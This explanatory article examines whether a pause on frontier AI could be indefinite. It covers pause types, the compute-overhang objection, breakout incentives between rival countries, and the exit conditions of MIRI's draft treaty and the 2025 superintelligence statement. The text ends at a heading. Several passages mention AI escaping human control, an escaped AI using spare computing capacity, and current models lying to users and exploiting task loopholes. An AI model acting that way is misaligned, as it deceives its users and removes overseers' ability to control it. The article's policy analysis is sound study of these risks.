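# Whether a pause on frontier AI could be indefinite rather than temporary

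## What an indefinite pause on AI would be

A pause on frontier AI is a binding or agreed stop to building artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated level. Researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed such stops since 2023, mostly out of concern that AI systems could escape human control or help people carry out attacks. The proposals differ in what they would stop and how they would end. Some would end on a set date. Others would last until somebody shows that more powerful systems are safe, or until governments allow work to resume, and a few would never end.

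An indefinite pause on AI is one with no fixed end date, so it could last two years or two hundred.

### What a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, and the work of building more capable ones. The frontier moves, so a limit that covered only the largest model of 2023 would cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

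Developers train a frontier AI model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a program on specialised chips and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Pause proposals mostly target training, so people could keep using existing models.

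The stated level can be an amount of training compute. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reported some agreement on an outline, though participants agreed on little else. Governments would ban models that need more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4, monitor the high-performance chips in their own countries and refuse to export such chips to countries that didn't join. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States. An American bill of September 2026 sets the threshold for "advanced" systems at 10²⁵ operations, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) adds that an official would adjust the figure every year.

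Other proposals define the level by capability, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The American bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. A British bill of the same month covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It makes no comparison with human ability, so it might include a system that is mediocre at most other things.

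Whether a pause limits compute or capability matters in practice, because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, while a capability may show up only in tests on the finished model. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have difficulty determining when improvements across many abilities add up to something unacceptable.

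### The overhang objection

An overhang is the extra capability that developers could reach quickly once a restriction ends, because computing power or methods improved while it held. The objection to pausing is that it could create an overhang. AI improves because chips become faster and cheaper and because researchers find methods that get more out of each operation. As Astral Codex Ten put the argument, a pause might slow the methods slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but would not slow the chips at all. Suppose that a law limits every training run to 10²⁵ FLOP for six years while the price of computation halves every two years. At the end, the money that used to buy 10²⁵ FLOP buys eight times as much. Without the law, a developer might have doubled the size of its runs three times, with a chance to find and correct faults after each doubling. Once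 the law ends, the developer can take the whole eightfold step at once, which is equivalent to a sixteenfold step if methods have also become twice as efficient. The pause would then have replaced gradual progress with a jump to systems that nobody has had the chance to study.

The jump in this example happens because somebody lifts the limit after six years. If the limit had stayed, the cheaper chips would still have accumulated, but no developer could lawfully have used them for a larger run. The objection therefore depends on whether and how a pause ends.

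### Four ways to end, or not to

Pauses fall into four kinds by their endings:

- A dated pause ends on a day, or after a period, that its authors fix at the start.
- A conditional pause ends when a stated finding comes true, for example that developers can reliably control larger models.
- A discretionary pause ends when a body with the power to end it decides to do so.
- A permanent ban is a prohibition that its authors mean never to end, or that in fact never does.

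An indefinite pause has no set end date and may be conditional or discretionary. A conditional pause ends on a finding that its rules specify in advance, while a discretionary pause ends when the body in charge decides to end it. That finding or decision is the pause's exit condition.

#### Example

If several governments agreed to stop all training above a certain size "until an expert panel certifies that larger systems are safe", the pause would be indefinite because the agreement has no end date. The pause would be conditional if the panel had to certify as soon as developers passed a published test, and outsiders could then follow how close it was to ending. If the panel could weigh whatever it liked, including jobs, public opinion and relations between the governments, the pause would be discretionary, and outsiders could only guess when it would end.

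Real proposals often blend the two, because somebody has to judge whether a condition such as "sufficient safeguards" holds. Conditions also differ in who can bring them about. A government can finish setting up a regulator, but it cannot order scientists to agree that a technology is safe. Some conditions have nothing to do with safety. Participants in the 2023 debate discussed a "surgical" pause, in which the leading country stops just before AI becomes dangerous and restarts just before a rival catches up, whatever the state of safety research. Astral Codex Ten suggested that if the rival were two years behind, the pause should last slightly less than two years.

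These kinds of pause are defined by what the rule says, but a pause may last longer or shorter than its rule provides. A legislature can extend a pause with an end date or repeal a permanent ban. A conditional pause whose condition nobody ever meets is permanent in effect, even if no one intended that.

An indefinite pause can be practically certain to end eventually. If a pause still in force at the start of a year always has a 10% chance of ending during that year, the probability that it is still in force after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, or about 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty. Such a pause lasts ten years on average. With a constant annual chance of 2%, the average is fifty years. A pause has a real prospect of lasting for ever only if its annual chance of ending shrinks quickly towards zero. If that chance started at 10% and halved every year, the probability that the pause never ended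 would be about 81%.

Two processes affect the annual chance that an indefinite pause ends. Entrenchment, the process by which a restriction becomes harder to lift the longer it lasts, lowers that chance. Defection means building restricted AI, openly or in secret, while others keep to the pause. The prospect of defection raises the chance by giving the others a reason to resume. How long the pause lasts depends largely on which process is stronger, and that may change over the years.

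### Barnett's narrower definition

Matthew Barnett, who wrote against an indefinite pause in the 2023 debate, used the term in a stricter sense. He meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. He added that they need not last for ever. By advanced AI he meant AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 per "subjective hour", roughly an hour's worth of human thinking.

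Barnett's ten-year test measures how long the technology is delayed, which can differ a good deal from how long the law is in force. If advanced AI would have spread in 2032 without restrictions, a law meets the test only if it holds the spread back until after 2042. If the technology would not have arrived before 2045 anyway, a law in force for eighteen years, from 2027 to 2045, might delay it very little. Nobody can observe when AI would have spread without the law, so we can only estimate whether a given pause has passed the ten-year mark.

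Barnett's definition is stricter about length than the plain sense of "no end date". A stop that lasted only until a new regulator began work, two years later, would be indefinite in the plain sense but far too short to meet Barnett's definition. That definition also covers pauses in any form, including licensing rules so severe that nobody can satisfy them, even if no statute contains the word "pause".

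### Where the main proposals fall

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The letter, quoted in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". Among the early proposals, this comes closest to a dated pause, but "at least" sets a minimum and no maximum. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, asked for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide". A moratorium with no end date and no stated finding that would end it lasts until the governments behind it choose to lift it, so it is closest to the discretionary kind.

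Two proposals from late 2025 tied the end of a pause to safety. The October superintelligence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an international agreement that would remain in force until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

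The AI companies have asked for less than an indefinite pause. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down or temporarily pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. "Temporarily" means that a pause is intended to end, but it sets no date. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He was asking for slower progress, not a two-year pause, and wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

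A British bill of September 2026 would prohibit superintelligence outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American bill the same month. Some news reports call the whole American bill a "pause" or a "ban", but it includes both. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has made safety rules.

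A permanent ban can be narrower in scope than a short pause. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the British bill, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. Miotti also argued that banning only superintelligence would let other AI development continue. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped far more of the work then under way, but only for perhaps half a year.

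New proposals followed between October and December 2026. In one, more than two dozen academics suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. One of the academics, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the stop on training would be "temporary but durable" and last maybe ten years. Because it has an approximate length, this pause is closer to a dated pause than to an indefinite one.

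On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The plan amounts to a series of conditional pauses, one at each threshold. OpenAI's leaders also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, so they accept, at least in words, that one of those pauses might never end.

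In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the legislation he outlined would still hold back particular models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models further. Unlike the wait, the thresholds have no time limit, so a company that could not meet them would in effect face a conditional pause. TechRadar reports that Sanders said in December that he would revive the American bill when the new Congress convenes in January.

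| Proposal | What would end it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | The passing of at least six months | Dated, with no maximum |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium, 2023 | A decision by governments | Discretionary |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Conditional |
| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Conditional |
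| Anthropic's option to pause, June 2026 | A joint decision by governments and developers | Discretionary, meant to be temporary |
| Amodei's "extra year or two", September 2026 | Nothing to end: training continues | Slowdown, not a pause |
| British bill, September 2026 | Nothing | Permanent ban |
| American bill, on superintelligence, September 2026 | Nothing | Permanent ban |
| American bill, on advanced AI, September 2026 | A staffed department with safety rules | Conditional |
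| Halt to training chips, October 2026 | The passing of about ten years | Dated, approximately |
| OpenAI's rising limits, November 2026 | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Conditional, in stages |
| Amodei's outline for legislation, November 2026 | A wait of 60 to 90 days; safety thresholds | Slowdown with dated and conditional brakes |

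## The reply that overhang matters only if the pause ends

The overhang objection assumes that developers will eventually be free to use the computing power and methods that accumulate during a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman examined that assumption in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He argued that overhang doesn't matter if a limit on training compute is stable and developers cannot evade it. What they could do without the limit would make no difference, because they would have to comply with it.

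The inference is valid, because overhang does harm only when a developer uses it, which requires the limit to end or the developer to get round it. The dispute is about whether a real pause would last and whether it would stop developers from getting round it. Stein-Perlman thought it plausible, though far from inevitable, that a ceiling on training compute would suddenly disappear, for example because it expired or a court struck it down.

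### What the two conditions require

A limit can change and still be stable for this purpose, as long as nobody lifts it suddenly. A ceiling that rises a little each year doesn't release the whole overhang at once. Stein-Perlman therefore expected a limit to cause rapid progress later only if it ended or failed suddenly and developers could then largely catch up to where they would have been without it.

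The reply holds only if no developer that could build frontier AI evades the pause. If one company or government gets around the limit, the pause has ended for that developer even if the law is still in force, and it can use all the cheaper chips and better methods developed since the pause began. Evasion also tends to become easier as training gets cheaper.

A pause can fail even if nobody repeals it or runs a secret project. The essay *We're Not Ready* considers a ban on large training runs that still allows chip production, research into methods and improvements to finished models. Developers might find a new way to scale up that the ban's wording doesn't cover. Regulators might accept safeguards that look convincing but don't work, or people might conclude that the pause's advocates had raised a false alarm. *We're Not Ready* warns that in each case, progress could then be much faster,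 and the international race more intense, than if nobody had paused.

The reply also applies only to what the limit restricts. A limit on training does not restrict inference, and Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, pointed out in *AI pause will likely backfire* that existing models would keep getting more powerful as hardware improved. With cheaper chips, a user can afford to have a model produce many answers, compare them and check its own work. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that about 10,000 processors trained GPT-4, while about eight can run it. The reader worried that an AI that escaped to other computers would find far more capacity than it needed. A limit on training would not remove this danger even if it were never lifted or evaded, because the AI could use that capacity without any further training.

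### The chance that a pause ends

Nobody can know in advance that a pause will be stable, but we can ask how likely it is to end, when, and how much harm the jump would do at that point. The expected harm from overhang is a sum over years:

expected harm = Σ (probability that the pause ends in year *t*) × (harm of the jump in year *t*)

The probability that a pause ends in a given year is the probability that it is still in force when the year starts, multiplied by the chance that it then ends during that year. The harm of the jump is the extra harm compared with gradual progress. Stein-Perlman's reply describes the case in which the chance of ending is zero every year, so the sum is zero.

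Even a small annual chance of ending adds up over a long pause. If that chance is a constant 5%, a pause has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. For a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, the annual chance of ending must be about 0.2%. That is hard to achieve for a policy that has to survive a dozen or so elections in each participating democracy.

When a pause ends also matters, because overhang grows the longer the pause lasts. The table below shows two kinds of pause over twenty years. **The annual chances of ending are invented for illustration and are not estimates.** In the first kind, the pause becomes more entrenched, and its annual chance of ending halves every five years. In the second, pressure to end the pause grows, and the chance doubles every five years.

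| Period | Entrenchment: annual chance of ending | Entrenchment: share of pauses that end | Growing pressure: annual chance of ending | Growing pressure: share of pauses that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 20% | 67% | 2% | 10% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 10% | 13% | 4% | 17% |
| Years 11 to 15 | 5% | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| Years 16 to 20 | 2.5% | 2% | 16% | 28% |
| Still in force after year 20 | | 13% | | 20% |

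More pauses survive under growing pressure than on the entrenchment path, but growing pressure is worse for overhang because 53% of pauses end in years 11 to 20, when the overhang may be large. On the entrenchment path, two thirds end within five years, when little overhang has built up.

To compare the two paths, we can measure the jump in doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. Belrose expected this power to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, which would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If every pause that ends does so in the middle of its five-year period, the jump is one, three, five or seven doublings, depending on the period. Counting pauses that survive as zero, the expected jump across all pauses is 1.4 doublings on the entrenchment path and 3.8 under growing pressure. If harm is proportional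 to the number of doublings, growing pressure is 2.7 times as harmful as entrenchment. If harm is proportional to computing power itself, which is a much steeper relationship, growing pressure is about 7.5 times as harmful.

Pauses that survive to year 20 also face different prospects. If the annual chance of ending on the entrenchment path keeps halving every five years, about 12% of the original pauses never end. Under growing pressure, fewer than 4% of the original pauses reach year 30 even if the annual chance stays at 16%. A pause's long survival is therefore weak evidence that the overhang will stay unused, unless the annual chance of ending is also falling.

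Considering only the risk from overhang, a pause is fairly safe if it ends early or never ends, but dangerous if it lasts ten or twenty years and then collapses.

### How large the jump would be

The harm of the jump depends on how quickly AI would progress after a pause. Stein-Perlman described two simplified possibilities. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind its previous path. There would then be no jump, and the overhang objection would fail even if the pause ended. In the other, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been. He thought the truth lay in between but did not know where. One reason to doubt a full catch-up is that developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier.

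There is little historical evidence for a full catch-up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which did not rise significantly between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other purposes but also produced jet engines. Once private buyers could get them, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to the earlier trend.

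Heninger suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors and researchers move to other fields during a ban, and researchers are slow to come back. AI is also a major market for the most advanced chips, so a pause might slow the hardware improvements that are supposed to create the overhang. He concluded that AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if anyone lifted the ban at all.

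AI may be a special case, however. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Methods may keep improving as well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on compute, and found that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. Heninger's search is good evidence that technologies don't normally catch up fully, but weaker evidence about a technology whose main input might become sixteen times cheaper in ten years.

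*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models a possible intermediate outcome. It assumes that developers' total computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that a developer with four times the research compute makes progress twice as fast. In the model, moving from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months without a pause. Gan's figures imply that it would take about 11 months if developers first paused for a year, and about six and a half if they paused for two. A one-year pause would delay AI that surpasses human scientists by only about five months, and safety researchers would have about seven fewer months to study the systems that appeared along the way.

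A developer doesn't have to use the whole overhang for speed. A second paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), showed that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path exactly with an eighth of its computing power, where it would previously have needed half. The laboratory could use the difference for safety research. But it would have little commercial reason to, so the size of the jump depends partly on the rules that replace the pause.

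Some pause advocates dismiss overhang for a different reason. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), a response to the writer Anton Leicht, argues that compute overhang doesn't matter much because automating AI research will speed up progress far more than overhang would. That automation could happen with or without a pause. But in Gan's model the two effects multiply rather than add, since better models make each unit of computing power more productive. If that is right, overhang would matter most when AI is doing the research, which is the situation pause advocates fear.

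### Whether overhang would itself prolong a pause

Barnett argued that the annual chance of the pause ending and the harm of the jump are connected, though the arithmetic so far treats them as separate. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump that would follow it. Governments can foresee this, so they may extend the pause or lift it only very slowly. Each extension adds to the overhang and makes the next decision about lifting the pause harder.

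Barnett meant this as a warning that a temporary pause could become indefinite, but it also supports the reply to the overhang objection. If governments are least willing to lift a pause when the jump in capabilities would be largest, then the worst jumps are also the least likely, and overhang would help entrench the pause.

Even so, the risk from overhang may not fall as a pause becomes less likely to end. On the invented entrenchment path, the annual chance of ending halves every five years, while on Belrose's figures the computing power that a dollar buys quadruples. If harm rises in proportion to computing power, the expected harm in each further year of a surviving pause doubles every five years, and the annual chance would have to fall by more than three quarters every five years for that harm to shrink. If harm rises only with the number of doublings, halving the chance is enough,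 though expected harm is somewhat higher in years 6 to 10 than in the first five years before it shrinks towards zero. Whether Barnett's effect could make a long pause safe from overhang therefore depends on how steeply harm rises with the size of the jump.

Fear of a jump is also a better reason to lift a pause slowly than to keep it forever. Stein-Perlman advised anyone proposing a ceiling to think about when it will end and what will replace it. He preferred safety audits of training runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, to a ceiling that ends after a while. Belrose argued that a phase-out can't fully solve the problem, because the hardware developers are legally allowed to use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

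#### Example

If governments limit training compute for ten years while the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, that computing power will double four times during the limit. If they then phase the limit out over five years, it will double twice more. For developers to make full use of the cheaper hardware by the end, the limit has to double six times in five years, or once every ten months. Without the pause, a developer with a constant budget would have doubled the compute in its training runs once every thirty months. A ten-year phase-out would slow the pace to one doubling every fifteen months, which is still twice the normal rate.

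Governments that fear a jump can reduce it by phasing out the pause more slowly. Belrose doubted they would manage this, because progress in countries outside the pause would pressure them to lift it quickly.

### The reward for breaking out

Barnett's argument works best when the governments that decide whether to lift a pause also control whether anyone makes the jump. If a rival can make the jump secretly, keeping the pause no longer prevents it. The overhang that makes governments afraid to resume also increases what a rival could gain by defecting.

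Gan worked out how this could affect an agreement between two countries, one of which is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep acquiring computing power. If the country that is behind secretly breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more computing power. After two years it needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only that gap would not notice it had less time to respond.

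Inspections can deter cheating if they are likely enough to detect it in time. In Gan's example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a breakout that the other fails to answer, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because the risk of ending up in a race then outweighs the possible gain of 0.7. As the time for a response shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, and the necessary intensity of monitoring more than doubles over two years.

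In the example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the agreement's value to either country after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until about month 32 of the planned 36, but at twice the cost the countries would never have a reason to begin. A verified commitment to equal safety research would extend the agreement to about month 25 by making cooperation more valuable to both countries.

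Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and the model treats any loss of the lead as decisive, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. In fact, under the model's own assumptions, the original leader would still reach the final level first even if it waited the full 36 months before resuming. The dates also depend heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would stop being worthwhile after about 11 months. If a pause reduced demand for chips, as Heninger expects, the agreement could last longer.

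The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. As long as usable computing power grows during a pause, a later breakout takes less time than an earlier one. Barnett's effect could still be stronger in an agreement whose members can easily and reliably check on each other, because each could then avoid the jump by leaving the pause in place. If they can't, a government that fears the jump has a reason to resume, because a rival may make the jump first.

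## The case for a pause that ends only when safety is shown

A government that fears a rival will break out of the pause may want to resume AI development before anyone knows whether more powerful systems are safe. Supporters of a pause with no end date want governments to wait until developers can build superintelligence without a serious risk of catastrophe, even if that takes decades.

Proponents base their case on how bad a mistake would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement to prevent that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argued that even a 10% chance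 of extinction would justify the agreement. They pointed out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people.

The technical problem is alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that match what people want. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of internal numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them why the model made a choice or how it would act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues noted that developers have failed to stop current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. The researchers expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

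### Why advocates reject a fixed term

If alignment is the problem, the danger passes when researchers solve it, and a date chosen in advance has no connection with that.

#### Example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that researchers solve alignment within five years, a 50% chance within twenty and an 80% chance within fifty. A five-year pause would have an 80% chance of ending too early. A fifty-year pause would still have a 20% chance of ending too early, and a 50% chance of lasting at least thirty years longer than necessary. A pause that ended when researchers solved the problem would avoid both errors, as long as somebody could tell that they had solved it.

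Advocates think ending a pause too early is a more serious error than ending it too late, because a late end would mean losing years of benefits from AI, while an early one might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accepted that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but thought it might not be enough. They preferred to prepare for a long halt that world leaders could shorten.

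Governments could extend a dated pause, so the choice of a fixed or open term matters most when they disagree. Without an agreement, a dated pause expires and work resumes, while an indefinite pause continues. Someone who thinks a mistaken restart could be fatal therefore has good reason to prefer an indefinite pause.

Miotti called for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in an article that doesn't discuss how long the ban should last or what would end it. But his definition of superintelligence may contain an exit condition. He describes it as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A very capable system that people could reliably control would fall outside that definition, so a developer who could demonstrate control in advance might be able to build one while the ban was still in force.

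### What the time is for

Most advocates of an indefinite pause want somebody to build superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues sketched a possible path in six stages. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage, and the world prepares for superintelligence in the fifth and puts the solutions into practice in the sixth. The preparation would include alignment research, preventing misuse, managing economic and geopolitical disruption, and stopping a few people from gaining too much power. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, calls this "breathing room".

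Yudkowsky and Soares have also proposed enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that more capable researchers could solve problems that current researchers have not. If that meant selecting or editing embryos, the first people enhanced this way would need about twenty years to grow up before they could help. The draft agreement's list of tasks does not include enhancement, though Scher and colleagues expected the list might change as people learnt more.

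They thought the pause could last for decades but gave no narrower estimate, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. They argued that even if alignment turned out to be easy, world leaders would probably want at least some years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

The wait could be much shorter if AI systems did the alignment research themselves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes automated research as very important for this reason. It argues that safety work takes time at each stage of AI development, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough time to make the next generation safe. This supports waiting for a result at each stage, but doesn't imply that any one wait must last decades.

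Scher and colleagues doubted that automation would work. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Automation would also require either systems that try to help or a way to get useful work out of systems that don't, and Scher and colleagues thought neither was likely.

If the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers cannot test their solutions during a long pause that bars them from building such systems. They can study existing models, develop theory and look for ways to understand a model's internal workings. But at the end of the pause, somebody will still have to judge whether methods that work on weaker systems will work on a stronger one that nobody has built.

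### Who could end the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft prohibits members from developing or deploying superintelligence by any means, and from permitting work that materially advances towards it. Chip monitoring and limits on training compute support the prohibition. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unlike Miotti's definition, this one depends only on what the system could do, so even a perfectly controllable superintelligence would be illegal.

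The draft agreement is "of unlimited duration". Its members would hold a review conference every three years to assess whether the agreement was achieving its purposes, but the draft does not require the conference to consider whether superintelligence has become safe to build.

Only the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could amend the agreement, and both would have to consent. Other countries could only recommend amendments. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, and either Council member could veto its decisions. Work the agreement prohibits could later become legal through an amendment, a change to the training limits or an exemption. A country could also withdraw.

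| Route | Who decides | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | All members of the Executive Council | Any change, including an end to the ban on superintelligence |
| Higher training limits | The technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | Larger training runs, but not superintelligence |
| Exemption | The technical body, subject to the same veto | Specific activities, such as safety tests or medical technology |
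| Withdrawal | The country that leaves, after 12 months' notice | No frontier AI: the country must first give up or disable its large chip clusters |

A country therefore cannot lawfully resume development by withdrawing. It may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", but the remaining members could still act against it, by force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. An open-ended treaty can still collapse. Scher and colleagues cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which also had no end date and which the United States left in 2019.

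Scher and colleagues left the exact conditions for lifting restrictions open to debate but suggested that they might include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved alignment problems over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

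World leaders might add conditions of their own, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

These conditions appear in the paper's discussion, but not in the agreement's articles on purpose, review, amendment or withdrawal. MIRI's summary of all fifteen articles doesn't mention an exit test either. Under the legal text, the American and Chinese governments would decide together whether to end the pause, on whatever evidence they chose to accept.

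The two governments could together end the agreement without any evidence of safety if they stopped believing in the danger, while one that remained unconvinced could keep the prohibition in force regardless of the evidence. Scher and colleagues saw the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but it would also obstruct a justified decision to resume. If each government independently had a 20% chance of favouring resumption in a given year, the chance that both favoured it would be 4%. With five Council members instead of two, the chance that all favoured it would be about 0.03%. The governments would respond to much of the same evidence, so the chance of agreement should be higher, but each new member with a veto would still make a lawful ending less likely.

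### The October 2025 statement's two conditions

The October 2025 superintelligence statement sets clearer conditions than the MIRI draft, but doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met. Governments would lift its prohibition on developing superintelligence only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. A later version of the paper by Scher and colleagues presents the MIRI agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition. The agreement's suggested exit conditions include scientific consensus but not public support.

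The statement rules out lifting the prohibition before both conditions hold, but it does not require lifting it afterwards. A government could accept that scientists and the public were satisfied and still keep the ban.

Governments could measure scientific consensus on AI safety with a regular survey, but they would first have to decide whose opinion counts, what to ask and how much agreement is enough. Scher and colleagues cited a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. One possible test is whether fewer than 5% of respondents give such a high figure in three successive surveys.

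That would measure general opinion about AI, but the statement asks for agreement that superintelligence "will be done" safely. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a particular company or government would follow it. A useful survey would have to ask about a specific project and its safeguards. The result could also depend on who is surveyed, since many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that want to build it.

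**Public support.** The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the statement. Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure doesn't establish that, because the other 95% may include people who are undecided or who want a regulated race.

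The poll suggests that public support is lacking now, but it doesn't establish what "strong" support would be. It's unclear whether 60% would be enough, whether one poll would do or support would have to last several years, and whether people outside the United States would count. The 64% had accepted a conditional position, so some of them might change their minds once scientists agreed. Others might object for religious or economic reasons that no safety research could address.

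The statement's supporters don't all have the same standard in mind. In the institute's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, described the statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" and not as a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. A government could meet Russell's standard long before it met Bengio's. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence would by definition be beyond human control, which leaves no obvious way to satisfy the condition.

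Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to the statement's conditions. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. He was concerned about waiting "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue in practice under that rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

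Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement. The comparison supports agreeing on a goal before the details, but it is less useful for setting an exit condition, because a ban on child labour doesn't need one. A reader of Mowshowitz's post suspected that the statement's two conditions would hold AI back more or less for ever, and asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both.

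### Whether anyone could show that an AI is safe

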